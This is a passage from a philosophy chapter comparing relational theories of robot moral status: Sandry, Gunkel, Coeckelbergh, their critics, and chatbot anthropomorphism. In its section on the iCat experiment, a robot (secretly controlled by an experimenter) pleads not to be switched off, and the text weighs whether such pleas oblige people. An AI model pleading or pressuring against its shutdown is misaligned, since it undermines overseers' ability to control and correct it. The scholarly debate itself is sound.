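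The chapter also discusses the philosopher Paula Sweeney, who proposes in *Social Robots* that social robots are embodied fictional characters. On Sven Nyholm's summary of her view, it makes sense to respond to them emotionally, but giving them moral consideration is a category mistake. Like tempered anthropomorphism, this view allows for strong feelings without false beliefs. Sweeney is much clearer than Sandry about what people owe robots. Her model fits AUR less well, because the lamp's knowledge of the sequence was not fictional and the participant was right to act on it.

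Most ethicists who write about humanlike chatbots are less favourable to anthropomorphism than Sandry. For *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) screened 619 records and kept 22 studies, 17 of them from 2025. These studies focus mainly on risks. Users may treat a chatbot as an expert, believe that it cares about them, or give it the role of friend or partner. They may then rely on it too much, disclose too much or put off seeking help. The studies discuss benefits, such as easier access to care, more cautiously.

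The review maps ethicists' arguments and does not measure how often these harms occur. Only six of the 22 studies were empirical. Ferrario and colleagues' overall finding also does not contradict Sandry. They report no general verdict for or against anthropomorphism, because whether it is acceptable depends partly on whether the humanlike design is disclosed and suits the context, and on whether users knowingly treat the exchange as make-believe. This "as-if" attitude is close to what Sandry recommends.

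It is harder to value a chatbot while remembering that it is a machine. A soldier can see the robot's tracks and arm, but a chatbot's user sees almost nothing except its language, which is its most humanlike feature. Even the reminder that it is a machine usually comes in a fluent sentence beginning with "I". Mistakes that no person would make can also remind users, but these become rarer as the systems improve.

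Still, Jibo and TARS suggest that having a body is not decisive. Cooper could do something to TARS in conversation that kept reminding him it was a machine, and a chatbot can have equivalents. A user who changes a chatbot's personality in a menu, or asks it for five different answers to the same question, does something she could not do to a friend. A single notice at the start of a session is weaker, because tempering has to be continual. Ferrario and colleagues point out that companies may have reason to make chatbots more humanlike to keep users engaged, and such companies would have little reason to add such reminders.

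Tempering would also help with only some of the risks in the review. It corrects false beliefs, such as the belief that a chatbot understands grief or has a doctor's judgement. But a lonely user with no false beliefs, who knows she is talking to a machine and changes its settings whenever she likes, may still spend her evenings with it instead of her friends.

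## Sandry compared with Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, and how others cite her

Sandry, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh all start from what happens when a person meets a robot and leave the question of what the robot is until later. None of them judges a robot's worth by how closely it resembles a human. Sandry objects to treating the humanoid robot as the ideal communication partner, while Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object to an ethics in which humans rank everything else against themselves. Sandry does not work out how her view differs from theirs, so the differences below are inferences from their writing.

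### Responding to a robot and knowing what it is

Gunkel's main claim, as he and Coeckelbergh write, is that before we know anything about what something is, "we have already been called upon and obligated to make a decisive response". Tempered anthropomorphism can begin in much the same way, with a first impression that comes before any thought. But the correction that follows depends on knowing that the robot is a machine and, with a household robot, whether someone has backed up its memory.

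Tempering may also reduce what people think they owe a robot. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, point out that the more human people judge something to be, the readier they are to give it a moral value like that of a human. If so, someone who keeps reminding herself that her robot is a machine also reduces her concern for it. Sandry would resist this conclusion, because she wants the reminder to show that the robot is a different kind of other, not a lesser one, but the same reminder also helps soldiers send a robot they are fond of towards a bomb.

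Sandry treats the fact that a robot is a machine as the fixed point people return to. Coeckelbergh would be suspicious of reminding people of this, because he does not think "machine" is a neutral word, and he would want to know how it came to mean what it does.

Sandry and Coeckelbergh also have different aims. Coeckelbergh wants to explain how people come to ascribe moral status. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, he treats the identities of both humans and robots as dependent on their relations, so living with intelligent robots changes people. Sandry asks how people and robots can communicate well. There is often a practical test of whether they have, but nobody can check an ascription of moral status that way. For example, AUR, a robotic lamp, and its human partner succeeded when the right light fell on the right lectern.

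### A robot that pleads to stay on

In the iCat experiment, an experimenter asked participants to switch off a robot they had been playing a game with, and the robot begged them not to. Every participant complied, but we can't infer from this what they ought to have done.

Someone who takes the properties approach would ask whether the robot can suffer or has any interest in continuing to run. The plea matters only as evidence of this, and the iCat's plea was no evidence, because a hidden experimenter was controlling the robot. So on this approach the woman may turn the dial. She might have to be more careful with a machine whose workings were less clear. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, whom Gunkel and Coeckelbergh discuss as a recent defender of the approach, thinks that a high probability of sentience can be enough for moral status. She would then have to weigh that probability against any downside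 of leaving the robot on, and in this experiment there was almost none.

Gunkel would ask whether the robot confronts her as an other. If it does, she has an obligation before she learns of the hidden experimenter, and presumably learning of him or her does not cancel it. She is obliged to respond, but not to obey. She could refuse, ask the experimenter for a reason, or explain herself to the robot and then turn the dial. Gunkel's view rules out turning the dial as if nobody had spoken, but it is hard to derive more definite guidance from his view.

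Concern for a machine can even be a reason to switch it off. In *Socially robotic*, Yolgormez and Thibodeau (2021) describe Machine Ménagerie, a set of pocket-sized robots that Thibodeau built. He first ran their learning algorithm on a controller that could sense its own motion but had no motors. He was elated, then worried that he was "trapping it in a nightmare", and shut it down immediately.

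Coeckelbergh would be more interested in how switching off the iCat came to look like killing it. The instructions, the pleading and the slowing voice all presented the robot as something that could die. Participants would probably have hesitated less if the experimenter had asked them to "reset the device". Coeckelbergh would not conclude from this that the hesitation was foolish. In *Why Care About Robots?*, he argues that we have to attend to "verbal and non-verbal languages of suffering" to understand why people feel for robots, and asks for more caution and patience in thinking about moral standing (Coeckelbergh, 2018). This would support pausing before turning the dial, but it leaves open what should end the woman's pause.

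Sandry has written about the iCat, but she concludes with advice to designers, so we can only infer what she would tell the woman. She would probably begin by asking what the robot is communicating. AUR's double-take alerted its partner to a mistake she had missed, and a plea might also be informative, for instance if the robot has not finished saving its memory. On this reading, the woman should listen, remember that she is dealing with a machine, and find out whether a backup exists. If it does, she can switch the robot off with little regret. If it does not, Sandry's account gives the woman a reason for regret but no clear reason to refuse, and it places much of the blame on whoever built a robot that begs.

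The four views differ most clearly over the backup. It removes most of Sandry's difficulty. Under the properties approach, the backup helps if the robot has an interest in keeping its memories, but not if being switched off is painful. Gunkel has no obvious reason to care about the backup, since the robot's appeal to the woman is the same whether or not a copy exists. Coeckelbergh could say that the backup changes how the robot appears, because someone who knows about it no longer sees the switch as deadly.

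### Levinas in machine ethics

Gunkel calls his project "applied Levinasian philosophy". He holds that anything might take on a face, which he understands as something that happens in an encounter, not as a feature of an entity. Sandry's description of the robot Petit Mal turning its body towards a visitor fits this view well. However, Gunkel asks who can make a moral claim on us, while Sandry mostly asks who can take part in communication.

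In *Revealing the ‘Face’ of the Robot*, Benjamin Wohl of Lancaster University argues that a robot can have a face in Levinas's sense because of what its users don't know. He observes that people who write about robot ethics tend to know how robots work, while most users do not. To a non-expert, he argues, a social robot is infinitely complex, as the other is for Levinas, so it can make an ethical demand on her just by being present. He even suggests that a machine that passed the Turing test, by convincing people through text alone that it was human, would create such a demand.

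This is nearly the reverse of Sandry's view that people respect a robot better the more they understand how it differs from them. Wohl's version has the awkward consequence that a user's obligation to a robot would shrink as she learned how it worked, and engineers would owe least to the robots they knew best. Levinas thought that no one can fully understand the other, which is different from the other being complicated and unfamiliar.

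Thibodeau's experience also suggests that people can respond in this way even when they understand how a robot works, though it does not show that their concern is justified. A child asked him what would happen if he took away one robot's eye, so he pulled out its light sensor. The robot froze, then sped across the room between the legs of chairs and tables, and did not move normally again until several minutes after he put the sensor back. Thibodeau had built the robot and knew it should not have been able to steer like that. He allowed that it might have been a coincidence, but he still felt that he had "hurt the robot".

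Tatsuya Tachibana, a philosopher at Osaka University, doubts that Gunkel can take only the parts of Levinas he needs. In a talk in Japanese, *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点*, Tachibana (2023) identifies two ideas Gunkel borrows, that ethics comes before any account of what things are and that we must not reduce the other to a version of ourselves. Gunkel uses the second idea against Kate Darling, who would protect social robots in law partly because people cannot help anthropomorphising them. Gunkel thinks anthropomorphism is itself the problem. Sandry also dislikes turning the other into a copy of oneself, but she thinks people can only begin by anthropomorphising, so she asks them to correct the likeness instead of avoiding it.

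Tachibana first objects that Levinas may have relied on a property after all. Levinas wrote in *Totality and Infinity* that to recognise the other is to recognise a hunger, so the other who obliges me seems to need a vulnerable body that depends on food. Animals have such a body, but a robot would have one only if somebody deliberately built it that way, and on some views creating another being that can suffer would already harm it. The objection applies almost literally to Sandry's helium blimps, whose "hunger" is not a need to eat.

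Tachibana also suggests, tentatively, that hunger may matter because the hungry being could die but has not died yet, rather than because it is in pain. This creates a difficulty for Sandry, who advises designers to build robots that do not seem able to die. If Tachibana is right, Sandry's advice would protect users by removing what might have made the robot an other in Levinas's sense.

The second objection concerns other people. Levinas held that when I face one person, a "third party" is also present, meaning the other people to whom I am responsible. I therefore have to compare their claims, and justice begins with that comparison. Tachibana imagines someone who comes to care for a pet robot. Her affection alone does not give the robot a moral status that society recognises, nor does it settle what she should do if the robot and another person come into conflict. Tachibana finds no account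 of this in Gunkel. Sandry's soldiers do make such comparisons, since they put a robot's survival below their own each time they send it to a bomb. But this ranking comes from their job, not from any principle in Sandry's theory.

### Objections to relationalism and the replies

Gunkel and others present the relational approach as a way beyond human-centred ethics. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that it puts humans back at the centre, relies indirectly on properties, and has potentially absurd implications in edge cases. His first charge depends on distinguishing ethical anthropocentrism, in which only humans matter morally or they matter much more than anything else, from axiological anthropocentrism, in which other things can matter but only because humans find value in them. A theory that gives robots moral status because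 of how humans relate to them can avoid the first kind and still be an example of the second.

Gunkel complained that in the usual theories humans are "judge and jury" over who counts. In *Thinking unwise*, Barrow (2022) replies that this is also true of Gunkel's theory, since a human still evaluates each relationship with a robot and often decides whether there will be one at all. In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to two other criticisms but not directly to this one. They say the relational approach lets people question human supremacy. They also say that what ultimately matters is "how we interact with these technologies and perceive them", which seems to concede much of Sætra's point.

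This charge affects Sandry more than any of the others. Her examples of the "non-human abilities" we should respect in machines are usually abilities that help a team, such as surviving an explosion or remembering a sequence. She rejects human likeness as the measure of a robot's value but often still judges robots by human purposes. The art robots she discusses are the exception, since they have no job to do. Yolgormez and Thibodeau went further by building robots that neither served human needs nor imitated human social behaviour. Gallery staff came to see them as friends and work companions, and kept the installation running for months after the exhibition ended. So people can value a strange machine that is of no use to them. But a filmmaker who borrowed the robots ended up "casting" the ones that gave the best performances, which meant valuing them for their usefulness again.

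Sætra's second charge is that how we relate to something depends on its properties, so relationalism is really a properties approach. Sven Nyholm makes a more careful version of this argument. In a passage that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote, he accepts that people do not usually establish the facts about others before working out how to treat them. But he thinks that properties, especially mental ones, still help determine which treatment is morally appropriate.

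Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they never meant to do without properties, which still play a part as they appear to people within a relationship. They also reverse Sætra's accusation and suggest that the properties approach has always been relationalism in disguise. This is a fair reply to Sætra, whose argument concerns what shapes people's relationships. It is less effective against Nyholm, because the order in which people notice properties does not determine how people ought to treat anything.

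The charge of hiding properties hardly applies to Sandry, because she openly includes how a robot moves, what it can sense and what it looks like in her explanation of why people respond to it as they do. Nyholm's point matters mainly for Sandry's 2018 claim that robots require a new type of obligation. If mental properties help determine how people should treat robots, she would have to say which ones her robots have, or why they don't need them.

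Other critics want a more thoroughly relational theory. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh quote Abootaleb Safdari, who calls Coeckelbergh's version "superficial" because it risks returning to the properties approach. Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, calls Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's view an "as-if properties approach" because, as she reads it, people still treat robots as if they had certain humanlike capacities. She also thinks it is a mistake to base ethics on appearances, because the same entity can appear differently to different people, while dignity is meant to protect every human life regardless of how anyone sees it.

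Puzio proposes an "eco-relational" approach, in which even human abilities depend on animals, machines and other nonhuman things. She argues, for example, that a surgeon and a surgical robot adapt to each other, and that what they do together is a "hybrid action", not two separate contributions. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer Safdari with their general reply about properties, and cite Puzio's article as a further development of relational ethics as well as a criticism. Sandry's teams, such as AUR and its partner, look much like Puzio's hybrids. Sandry's account of tempering is less relational, because a person does it in her own mind, whatever the robot does.

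The remaining objection is relativism. Barrow asks how the owner of a Jibo, the family robot, could justify condemning a stranger who mistreats it, since the stranger has no relationship with it. He also mentions Boomer, a military robot that received a funeral and two medals from its unit. Soldiers who had never worked with Boomer might see it as only one of many identical machines, and Barrow argues that relationalism gives us no way to decide which group is right.

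Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that standards can be relative without being arbitrary, because people have to establish them together and keep renewing them. Once a community has granted something a moral status, that status is a social fact that one member cannot change just by wanting to. This would give Jibo's owner an answer if her community had already accepted that robots like Jibo have moral status, but it does not help her much if she is still trying to persuade them.

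The same objection applies to Sandry's account. She explains why soldiers are more attached to a particular robot than repair technicians are, but gives no reason to think either group is mistaken. This may not matter in a theory of communication, but in a theory of moral status one would have to say whether the soldiers have noticed something the technicians have missed.

### Citations of Sandry's work

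Sandry's work plays little part in these arguments. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's 2025 chapter does not cite her, and neither do Barrow, Tachibana, or Yolgormez and Thibodeau, even though the last two write about robots similar to those that interest her. Five or six works are too few to show how the whole field treats her. But when others do discuss her, as Robert Craig does in endorsing her book and Wilson does in reviewing the handbook, they focus on communication and anthropomorphism, not on what people owe to robots.

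The most surprising omission of Sandry is in Juchniewicz (2024), *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, since "the technological Other" is also Sandry's term. Juchniewicz arrives at the idea from Hegel's theory of recognition. She starts with Nolen Gertz's explanation of soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots as solidarity with something that does the same job as a human. Juchniewicz replies that a cash machine also replaces a human worker, yet hardly anyone would risk their life for one. She thinks people respond instead to a robot's vulnerability and resistance, since someone can destroy it, but only by force. On her view, people can recognise a robot even though it cannot recognise them in return.

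Juchniewicz explains what in the robot prompts people's moral concern, which Sandry does not. However, the explanation could also apply to other objects, such as a locked door, which can resist force and break. Juchniewicz also discusses soldiers who risk their lives to rescue robots, and Puzio repeats a similar claim from Gunkel. Sandry's work would have been useful to Juchniewicz here, because she had found no evidence that soldiers even held favourite robots back from danger.

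Gunkel's "Other Things: AI, Robots, and Society" and Sandry's "Taking Social Machines Beyond the Ideal Humanlike Other" are adjacent chapters in *A Networked Self and Human Augmentics, Artificial Intelligence, Sentience*, edited by Zizi Papacharissi. Gunkel also edited the handbook that contains Sandry's 2024 chapter on anthropomorphism. He evidently thought the chapter worth including, but editors often publish work they disagree with, and he may disagree with this chapter because he has criticized anthropomorphism himself.
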